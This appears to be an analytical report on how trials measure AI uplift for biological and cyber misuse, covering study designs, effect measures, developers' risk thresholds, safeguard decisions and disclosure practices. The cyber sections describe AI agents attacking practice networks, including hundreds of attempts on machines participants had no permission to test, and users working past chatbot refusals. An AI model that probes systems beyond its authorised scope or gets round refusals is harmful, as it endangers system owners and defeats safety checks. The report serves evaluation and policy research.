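The average number of critical failures is also a poor guide to how often a protocol would have none. Suppose, unrealistically, that the 18 possible failures are independent and equally likely. With an average of 6.6 failures, about 1 protocol in 3,700 would have none, compared with about 1 in 140 for an average of 4.3 and about 1 in 7 for an average of 1.8. Reducing the average by a third, from 6.6 to 4.3, would therefore make a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely. These figures are not estimates, because errors cluster in difficult steps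 and careless participants make more of them. But a modest change in the average can accompany a very large relative change in the share of flawless protocols, which is the outcome that matters, even if such protocols remain rare.

Marks can also be much higher with AI even when no plan is workable. Anthropic reports that people with Opus 4.6 performed about twice as well as a control group in a trial of creative biology, but that experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In the weapons-plan trial, every participant made critical failures, with or without AI. If the outcome had been the share of plans without a critical failure, both groups would have scored zero and the ratio between them would have been undefined.

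Anthropic therefore had evidence that Opus 4 improved plans, but not that it enabled anyone to write one that would work. The improvement still matters because a group that starts with a better plan has fewer errors left to find, and real attackers could spend months correcting them rather than the two days allowed in the trial.

A perfect written protocol does not guarantee success in the laboratory, and Anthropic stresses that the work there would remain difficult even for experts. Anthropic's account of its biological testing describes a small 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures with or without Claude. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to help. Neither that pilot nor the larger Active Site trial tested whether people who write higher-scoring plans do better in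 the laboratory, so nobody knows how much higher a plan must score to change the outcome there.

The card for Mythos Preview also includes five protocols that the model wrote without a human participant. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for people working with the model. As with the test questions, participants may have added little to what the model wrote, although five protocols are too few to be sure.

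### Trials without an internet-only group

Anthropic's more recent system cards contain fewer comparisons of people with and without AI. In one exercise, ten biologists with access to Mythos Preview wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. The card calls this an uplift trial, but it had no control group, so it could not measure how much the model added. Graders instead judged how much the model had helped by reading the finished plans, and found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

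The card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes a chemistry trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but doesn't give the scores. With groups this small, a standard rank test can reach statistical significance only if the three control participants come last or very nearly last. "Significant" may mean "substantial" here, and a report should use the word only for the result of a statistical test.

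The same card describes a harmless exercise in plant biology, in which biologists were paired with people skilled at using AI. Three of the six pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six pairs had been equally good, generalist pairs would still have taken the top two places about one time in five. Because every pair had the model, the exercise could not show whether specialists would have done better without it.

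Graders estimated that the pairs' work, which took 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That is a 36-fold saving, assuming eight-hour days, but it rests entirely on the graders' guess because no one did the task without AI.

There was no uplift trial for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5, so the company relied on automated tests. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the tests rank models correctly. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on some of them, and Anthropic used other evidence to conclude that Opus 5 was less capable.

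Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports no results from an internet-only group either. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Biologists gave it a median of 2. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The ratings are ordered categories, so a 4 does not mean twice the uplift of a 2. In a repeat of the plant-biology exercise with five new pairs, the specialists scored marginally higher, the opposite of the earlier result.

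Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the biology results from their system card. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

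Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for the equivalent work with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. Fifteen days is a saving of about 7.5-fold, far below the 36-fold saving for Mythos 5. These two savings are not comparable because the tasks were different. Comparing them directly would make Mythos 5.2, the newest model, seem only a fifth as helpful as Mythos 5, which was released five months earlier.

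The participants' statements cannot replace a control group, because the participants had not tried the task without AI. The statements are also weak evidence of danger when every report scored poorly for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model does not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that it is unclear what score would have crossed it.

### Counting feasible protocols

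The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used an outcome that avoids some of these problems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on studies in which novices wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, using either AI or only the internet. The headline finding is that AI made novices almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol.

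That wording describes a risk ratio, which compares success rates. Unlike Anthropic's marks, success rates have a true zero. But the headline gives neither success rate, and researchers often describe odds ratios in the same words. If "five times" were an odds ratio, the risk ratio would be about 4.6 at a baseline success rate of 2%, 3.6 at 10%, and 2.8 at 20%. Reporting both success rates would show which ratio was meant and whether the novices went from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

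The same result can give a much larger ratio when reported as a gain in feasible protocols than as a gain in marks. The figures of "almost five" and 2.53 therefore do not show that AI helped the Institute's novices about twice as much as it helped Anthropic's contractors. Suppose that graders call a protocol feasible if it earns at least 60% of the marks, and that AI raises the average mark from 35% to 50%. If marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 5% of protocols are feasible without AI and about 25% with it. AI has then raised the average mark 1.4-fold and the share of feasible protocols fivefold.

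## Trials of AI help with cyberattacks

Few researchers have measured how much AI helps people attack computer systems. They seem to have published only three randomised trials, all in 2026, and none came from an AI developer. Most cyber studies use capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants break into a practice system and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Software can check the answer and log the time of every step, so these studies often report stages completed, tasks solved or hours taken, as well as whether participants succeeded.

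### Meta's 2024 study

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical employees without that background. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking exercise using search engines, then an hour on a different exercise of similar difficulty using Meta's model Llama 3 405B.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the exercise and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and took about two minutes less per phase. Neither group's change was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole exercise with or without the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice from the first hour may have made it look more useful. Some volunteers may also have felt more time pressure in the second hour, which would have made it look less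 useful.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects, yet call the uplift "negligible". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the model, calls it "insignificant", which is right only in the statistical sense.

### The randomised trials

The largest trial is one that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of its 157 participants could use leading chatbots of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack on a practice system.

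Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. RAND describes its estimates as generally not significant, but its summary doesn't give the completion rates or confidence intervals. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so the trial may understate how much a model without safeguards would help.

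*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a smaller trial of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent, a model that can run commands itself. Everyone had eight hours to test the same practice network.

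Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found a weakness on the network's internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. This is a gain of 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 20 to 69, without accounting for the pairing). The risk ratio is 4.3 (1.5 to 12.9) and the odds ratio is 10.5 (2.3 to 49).

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders need this skill as much as attackers do. Twenty-four novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, with AI features available for one of the two, chosen at random. Novices' "comprehension rate" rose by about 98% with AI, while experts gained little.

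Differences in design may explain why RAND's result was mostly null while Yu and colleagues found a large effect. RAND's participants used chatbots that often refused, whereas Yu and colleagues gave people an agent and chose a model that rarely refused. RAND's main outcome was also harder to achieve because it required a complete attack.

### Stages, tasks and points

A yes-or-no outcome counts someone who stops one step short of the end the same as someone who never started, but a count of completed stages distinguishes them. In RAND's trial, uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions of each chain, perhaps because AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. A stage count would show this early uplift even if nobody finished.

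Phases differ in difficulty, so "22% more phases" could mean that more people passed the easy first one. A report should show how many people completed each phase, as a share of everyone in the group. Meta instead plotted completed phases as a share of phases started. If AI helps four more people reach a hard phase and all four fail it, the completion rate for that phase falls even though nobody did worse.

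Counts of tasks or points allow even more choice. Yu and colleagues gave each weakness between one and eight points for severity, and their results support ratios from 2.2 to 7:

| Outcome per person | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, mean | 26.75 | 65.95 | 2.5 |
| Points, median | 13 | 56.5 | 4.3 |
| Weaknesses found, mean | 5.6 | 15.3 | 2.7 |
| Weaknesses found, median | 2 | 14 | 7.0 |
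| Machines with a weakness found, mean | 2.55 | 5.70 | 2.2 |

The ratios of medians are larger because a few people without AI scored very high and raised that group's mean. One of them had the highest score in the trial, 158 points. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, a result that depends less on such outliers.

Totals are even less reliable. Participants with AI made 505 attempts on machines they had no permission to test, 63 times the 8 made by the other participants. But four people made 87% of the 505. Fifteen participants with AI made at least one such attempt, compared with 2 of the others, a ratio of 7.5.

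### Why averaging only finishers' times misleads

RAND also reports that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These figures leave out everyone who failed to finish, which can distort the comparison when AI changes who finishes.

Suppose each group has ten people and an eight-hour limit. Without AI, four skilled people finish in three hours and the other six don't finish. With AI, four equally skilled people finish in two hours, four weaker people finish in seven, and two don't finish.

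| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean time, finishers only | 3.0 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Mean time, unfinished attempts counted as 8 hours | 6.0 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Median time, everyone | Over 8 hours | 7 hours |

If we compare only the people who finished, AI appears to have made people 50% slower, even though it slowed nobody down. This can happen because random assignment does not make the finishers in each group comparable.

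The third row is the restricted mean that the Active Site trial used for cell culture. Its value depends on the time limit, so a report has to state the limit. A graph showing the share of each group that has finished by each hour gives more information than this single average.

People who give up early should count as unfinished for the full eight hours. Standard methods for analysing completion times often drop people from the calculation when they leave, which assumes that they would have finished as often as those who stayed. People who left because they were stuck would probably have finished less often.

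RAND's figure of 2.2 could be too low or too high. If AI enabled slower novices to finish, the figure probably understates the time AI saved for people who would have finished anyway. If bad advice from the AI made slower people give up, the figure would be too high because the remaining finishers were faster to begin with.

### "Faster" and "more tasks"

"50% faster" can mean that a task takes half the time, or that people work at one and a half times the speed and save a third of the time. Basque and colleagues write in their abstract that people assessed familiar algorithms up to 2.4 times faster with AI. In their introduction, they call this a 238% decrease in analysis time, which is impossible because a 100% decrease would bring the time to zero. Working at 2.38 times the speed saves 58% of the time.

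Halving the time per task doubles the number of tasks solved only if the person is able to solve that many. Someone who needs two hours per task will solve four in eight hours. If AI halves the time but the person is able to solve only five of the tasks, the total rises from four to five, or 1.25-fold. AI can also help people solve harder tasks without making them faster.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. Its press release says AI reduced the time tasks took, "enabling up to 4.1x more output" for elite teams (Hack The Box (2026)). But SecurityBrief UK reports solve rates of 27% for the top AI-assisted teams and 16% for the top human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7. If these are the same teams, 4.1 cannot be the ratio of tasks solved. Pogorelec (2026) reports that AI-assisted teams in the company's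 benchmarks were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges.

SecurityBrief UK also reports a 3.2-fold advantage for AI-assisted teams among active participants. According to Hack The Box's report, 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge succeeded, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The ratio of these rates is 1.6, but their odds ratio is 3.2, so the 3.2-fold figure may be another odds ratio presented as a plain multiple. None of these figures reliably measures uplift, because the teams were not randomly assigned.

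Basque and colleagues' comprehension rate is the score for understanding a program divided by the time taken, as Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans vs. Machines*. A 98% rise could therefore mean about twice the understanding in the same time, or the same understanding in about half the time. A quick, shallow attempt can also get a higher rate than a complete one. Two of the seven available points in 20 minutes is a rate of 6 points per hour, whereas all seven in 100 minutes is 4.2. Researchers should report the score and the time separately.

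### Novices and experts

An overall average can hide which people AI affects most, so reports should show results for novices and experts separately. Meta, RAND, and Basque and colleagues all found larger gains for novices. In Hack The Box's contest, elite teams gained most and less-skilled teams did worse, but that comparison is weaker because the contest did not randomise teams. AI from 2024 and 2025 therefore probably helped novices more than experts on tasks within novices' reach, though the evidence is limited.

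RAND's gains of 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants do not by themselves establish that AI helped novices more. Suppose there were 40 people per group at each skill level, and AI raised completion from 20% to 38% among novices and from 91% to 96% among technical participants. The novices' gain would be 13 points larger, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from −9 to 35 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 960 people, six times as many as RAND had.

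Whether AI helps novices more also depends on the measure. In this example, AI helps novices much more in percentage points, but the odds ratio is about 2.4 at both skill levels. Reports should therefore give all four success rates, the difference between the two effects with its interval, and the scale on which the researchers tested that difference.

Skill with AI may matter as much as skill at hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 people in a university contest. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to an AI assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Everyone in the study could use AI, so these figures do not measure uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is even less suitable for estimating an effect size because its main subject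 was one novice, who was also the researcher.

### When the model can do the task alone

In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the challenges from their trial to Claude Code, an AI agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people intervened only when a process hung. In the original trial, participants had eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges, even with AI.

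A trial that compares only people with and without a chatbot would miss this change. Researchers now need to compare a person alone, a person with the model, and the model alone. Yu and colleagues ran all three on the same network with the same model:

| | People without AI | People with AI | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 26.75 (mean) | 65.95 (mean) | 76 |
| Weaknesses found | 5.6 (mean) | 15.3 (mean) | 22 |
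| Reached internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

In its only run, the model alone scored more points than the average person using it but did not reach the internal machines. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together can make progress that is difficult for either alone. One run is too little evidence for that, because a model that reached those machines 65% of the time, as often as people with AI did, would still fail about one run in three.

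Comparing people who use the model with the model working alone shows whether the people add anything. If the model does better alone, as Zhang and colleagues often found in biology, the measured uplift understates the danger, because a novice could leave the work to the model.

Results for a model alone also depend on how many attempts it gets and how many tokens, the units of text a model processes, it can use. Tang and colleagues allowed their agents up to three attempts per challenge. An agent with a 30% chance on each independent attempt would succeed 66% of the time. The best of their 12 combinations of agent and model would have placed second in the contest, but choosing the best of 12 after seeing the results biases the estimate upward. AISI, the UK institute, found that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens. A report should therefore state the number of runs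 and attempts, the token limit and any human help.

Doria and colleagues tested whether models match experts by comparing nine models with the top human group from Basque and colleagues' study, on the same two programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were non-inferior to that group on both programs, with a non-inferiority margin of one point out of seven.

In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest practice network the UK institute had built, Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. The practice network simulates that of a company producing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

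Once a model succeeds every time, the uplift it can give depends only on how often people succeed without it. If 5% of people succeed alone, the risk ratio is 20, but if 1% do, the same model has a risk ratio of 100. The cost, time and skill needed to use the model are then more informative than the ratio.

The comparison should still include people using the model, because practice networks are simpler than real targets. Sperisen and colleagues note that current practice networks lack defenders who detect and respond to an attack. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people using the strongest cyber models in real environments found that doing so may still require considerable expertise.

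## From a trial's effect to a judgement about risk

A trial estimates how much a model changes volunteers' success rate at one task. To judge the risk, a decision-maker also has to estimate how many people would attempt the harmful version, how often they would succeed without AI, and how much harm each success would do. If N people try, with a baseline success rate of p0 and a risk ratio of RR, then

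extra successes = N × p0 × (RR − 1)

Multiplying this by the average harm of a success gives the extra expected harm. A trial can't measure N, because researchers recruit the participants. It measures a baseline for volunteers doing a harmless task, but the formula needs the baseline of real attackers.

### The same ratio at two baselines

Suppose AI triples the success rate on two harmful tasks, and 1,000 people attempt each one. All the numbers are invented.

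| | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 0.01% | 5% |
| Success rate with AI | 0.03% | 15% |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.1 | 50 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.3 | 150 |
| Extra successes | 0.2 | 100 |
| Deaths per success | 100,000 | 20 |
| Extra expected deaths | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The easier task produces 500 times as many extra successes, but the hard task produces ten times as many extra expected deaths. The hard task's average of 0.2 extra successes also doesn't show the possible outcomes. Most likely nobody succeeds, but the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to about 26%.

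AI can also change how many people try. If access to a capable chatbot doubles the number of people attempting the hard task, expected successes rise sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6, although a perfect trial would find a threefold increase. If only half of the original 1,000 attackers use the model, the expected number of extra successes falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

Researchers disagree about which effect measure stays constant when the baseline changes, but choosing between the risk ratio and the odds ratio makes little difference here. A rise from 5% to 15% is a risk ratio of 3 or an odds ratio of about 3.4. Applied to a baseline of 0.01%, these give success rates of 0.030% and 0.034%. Adding the trial's 10 percentage points instead would give about 10%, which is absurd. The larger uncertainty is whether either ratio, measured on a task that one volunteer in 20 completes, also holds for a task that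 one attacker in 10,000 completes.

The attackers' baseline is usually the largest unknown. If the trial's confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.5 to 6, the number of extra successes on the hard task could range from 0.05 to 0.5. Even if the ratio is exactly 3, the number could range from 0.02 to 2 if the baseline could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1%. Recruiting more participants narrows the confidence interval but not the range for the baseline.

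When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it was not sure "how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift" and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates (quoted by Epoch AI).

### Gains across several steps

Making a weapon or attacking a network takes many steps, and small gains at each step can combine into a large one. Suppose there are five steps and AI raises the success rate at each from 50% to 65%, a ratio of 1.3. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the ratio for completing all five is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. The table compares this with two cases in which the gains combine differently.

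| | All five steps without AI | All five steps with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 3.1% | 11.6% | 3.7 | 8.5 points |
| One step has a 1% success rate, and AI doesn't help with it | 0.06% | 0.18% | 2.9 | 0.12 points |
| The same people succeed at every step | 50% | 65% | 1.3 | 15 points |

If AI has no effect on a bottleneck, that bottleneck reduces the ratio only slightly, but it greatly reduces the number of extra successes, to about one for every 860 people who try.

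In the last row, half the people have the skill to complete every step and the other half can complete none. AI gives the skill to another 15% of the people. The success rates for each step are the same as in the first row, so someone who saw only those rates could not tell whether the overall ratio was 3.7 or 1.3.

A bottleneck and correlated skill can also occur together. Suppose only 1% of people can get past the bottleneck, and these specialists would have managed the other four steps without AI. AI's help with those four steps then makes a difference only to people who will fail at the bottleneck, so the overall success rate stays at 1%.

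AI's effect on the chance of eventual success also depends on how many attempts someone can make. If AI doubles the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 20%, someone who can try ten times will eventually succeed 89% of the time instead of 65%, a ratio of only 1.4. But if AI raises the chance per attempt from 0.1% to 0.2%, the ratio after ten attempts is still almost 2. Repeated attempts are therefore a good substitute for AI help on easy steps but not on very hard ones.

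*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the published evidence for different stages of biological misuse. It describes uplift as large for information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for the whole sequence. It also notes that measured uplift for the whole sequence has not risen steadily from one model generation to the next. This is weak evidence against a steady rise, because a few small trials with different tasks would probably give irregular results even if uplift were rising steadily.

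### Novices or experts

After the Active Site laboratory trial, some commentators argued that uplift among experts matters more than uplift among novices. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a better model will probably help them first. If companies wait for novices to succeed before adding safeguards, they may act years too late. Some past attackers were highly trained. Members with graduate degrees led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

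One argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, we would expect about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology.

Novices can account for more of the added danger even if AI helps each of them very little, because they include 1,500 times as many potential attackers. Suppose AI raises experts' success rate from 5% to 10%, which adds 0.01 expected successes among those 0.2 experts. Raising novices' success rate from 0.001% to 0.003% would add 0.006 among the 300 novices, less than the increase among experts, but raising it from 0.01% to 0.03% would add 0.06, which is more. Nobody knows the true baselines well enough to choose between these cases.

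The reply also depends on the assumption that murderous intent is equally common in both groups, which the past attacks give some reason to doubt. And it leaves the point about timing unanswered. Even if novices eventually account for most of the danger, trials with experts could still give the earliest warning.

There seem to be no published laboratory trials of uplift among experienced biologists. Such trials are difficult partly because experts differ so much that small groups may not be comparable. Researchers could instead have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and randomise the order.

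### What companies count as significant help

In their safety frameworks, AI developers specify which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that six companies had adopted nearly the same biological threshold. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The table shows each company's wording as of May 2025. A dash means the quoted threshold includes no comparison.

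| Company | Amount of help | People helped | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" | Non-experts | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | People with basic technical backgrounds | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" | Actors with few resources | – |
| Meta | "sufficient" capabilities to succeed | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other public research or tools |
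| Microsoft | "significantly lowers the barriers" | Actors with low skill | – |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with basic technical backgrounds | Tools of 2021 |

None of the six gives a number or specifies whether to measure the help as a ratio or a difference. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers therefore have to use their own judgement, and suggests that they agree on what "significant" means. As of September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no newer brief on thresholds.

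Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but in late 2026 the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons still depended on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to develop a novel weapon. Neither threshold includes a number, although the policy does use one for a different risk. Version 3.1, which Anthropic (2026) published in April, clarifies a threshold based on AI doubling the rate of progress in AI research.

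According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model can reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". This threshold doesn't depend on uplift, so testing the model alone is more relevant to it than a trial with people.

Even if companies agreed on a number, the choice of comparison could change the answer. Suppose novices succeed 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, 2% with everything available today except a new model, and 4% with that model. The model gives fourfold uplift compared with the 2021 tools and twofold uplift compared with today's. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an up-to-date comparison can hide a dangerous rise in what people can do, while a fixed one may become unrealistic. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called the first danger a "boiling frog" problem.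 If each of four model generations raises the success rate by half, the rate ends up about five times as high, though no single increase looks dramatic.

Crossing a threshold also only partly determines what a developer does next. Anthropic, for example, separates its own plans from the measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit unconditionally to following those recommendations by itself.

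### The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its reason was that the model's knowledge had improved so much that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It did not claim that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

Epoch AI examined this decision, along with eight developers' biological testing of their models, and judged the decision largely justified. Its researchers did not think the tests were strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They argued that a poor score on a knowledge test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. The tests hardly covered hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. Anthropic's uplift trial was hard to interpret because the company had not published the grading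 rubric or the range of possible scores. But the evidence made serious help plausible and did not rule it out.

That conclusion makes sense if unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a missing safeguard could. But poor tests can never rule anything out, so a developer that relies on them might keep burdensome safeguards on a harmless model. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its framework.

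In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold, CB-2, though it already treated the model as having crossed the lower one. Its main evidence was that the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when experts and non-experts tested it.

Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, but they objected that the decision relied so heavily on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three experts assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also thought that an automated test of RNA sequence design might have understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the test and the model had a limit of one million tokens, which the reviewers estimated gave people two to ten times the model's resources. The prices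 they quote suggest a larger gap, with $300 to $750 for a specialist's time and about $50 for tokens, although the model also had a graphics processor for calculations.

Their most serious objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a nearly final version of the model to assess other risks. Independent checking matters more for the decision on Mythos 5.1 than for the one on Opus 4, because an error on Mythos 5.1 would mean that necessary safeguards are missing, while an error on Opus 4 would mean only that Anthropic added unnecessary ones.

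### What researchers say about using trial results

Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025. They approached 53 people with experience of uplift studies, and 16 agreed to take part. Only one of the 16 was from an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers use results internally.

Several of the researchers worried that decision-makers use a trial to answer a question it was not designed to address. A trial estimates how well people use a model today, but a decision to release the model also depends on how well they will use it in a few years. One researcher said that someone with no experience of AI might gain little at first but succeed after six months of practice. Another had seen a model begin refusing more requests while the team was preparing a study, apparently after an unannounced update.

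Readers often cannot tell what a trial involved. One interviewee said that developers' model cards do not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned a whole project. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, which requires comparable results.

A literature review from mid-2026 reduces the results of 11 biological uplift trials to arrows and dashes, with an asterisk for statistical significance. These symbols don't show the size of an effect, the baseline or the confidence interval. The Los Alamos pilot gets an upward arrow, although it had only ten participants and its results were compatible with no effect. The review also concludes from the two laboratory trials that any uplift for novices is too small to be dangerous. Those trials cannot support that conclusion, because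 the larger trial's results were compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by 2.6. How dangerous such an increase would be depends on how many people try and what they could do.

### Trials that nobody outside can read

Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and three would probably remain unpublished. The true share of unpublished trials may be higher, because people who work under confidentiality agreements are less likely to give interviews.

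The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 count listed a trial only for Anthropic. It evidently left out older work, since OpenAI and Meta had both published studies in 2024. Epoch AI checked eight developers in June 2025, and four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) appeared to have released no information about any biological testing.

Claims about unpublished trials are hard to verify. The review with the arrows says that Meta tested novices with Llama 4, a model from April 2025, but gave no results. The Future of Life Institute's count lists no trial for Meta. Anthropic's chemistry trial of Mythos 5 is a clearer case, because the company itself reported "significant uplift". It didn't give the scores, though, so readers can learn that a trial took place but not how large the effect was.

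### Reporting standards and legal duties

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed standard for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological risk. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts, and its first version has 28 criteria. Among other things, a developer should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, give the uncertainty around each result, and say what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

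The criteria apply to benchmark tests of models, not to trials with people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with the standard and describes its scope in the same way. However, an appendix to the standard provisionally advises researchers running uplift trials to explain how they chose the task and recruited participants, what AI training and tools participants had, whether safeguards were on, and which effects the trial was large enough to detect.

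There seems to be no version of STREAM for trials with people. The closest substitute is the set of 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Under these guidelines, researchers should report the effect in its original units, a standardised effect size, a 95% confidence interval and a threshold for practical importance set before the analysis. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists uplift studies as a separate type of evaluation in its best-practice document.

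According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act makes evaluations of frontier models mandatory, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. But a general duty to evaluate a model or report the results does not by itself require a trial with people, or ensure that a developer that runs one will publish both groups' success rates.

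### Withholding details for security

Some details of a misuse trial could help an attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025, sorts information into three levels:

- **Public:** the research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds and performance, main findings, and limitations such as low statistical power.
- **Trusted experts and governments:** full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods, and detailed interpretation of the results.
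- **Only those who need the information to act:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, similarly allows evaluators to withhold hazardous datasets and attack methods. Zhang and colleagues recognised that the results of their trial on biology questions might draw attention to what AI can do for novices, but argued that hiding them would make it harder to govern the technology. They therefore reported aggregate results and left out operational details.

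Security is a poor reason to leave out the number of people in each group, the number who succeeded, the range of a scale or the meaning of "± 13%", because these details contain no instructions for an attacker. A high success rate could attract attention, but so could a developer's announcement that it cannot rule out serious help with weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum also lets the level of disclosure depend on the results, so a developer might publish its reassuring findings and keep the alarming ones private. Anyone who combined the published trials would then underestimate AI's effect. Suppose many developers each run a trial with 100 people per group, and AI truly raises the success rate from 10% to 20%. If they withhold every statistically significant increase and publish the rest, the published trials will show an average gain of only about six percentage points. Developers could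 avoid this bias by deciding what to publish before they see the results.

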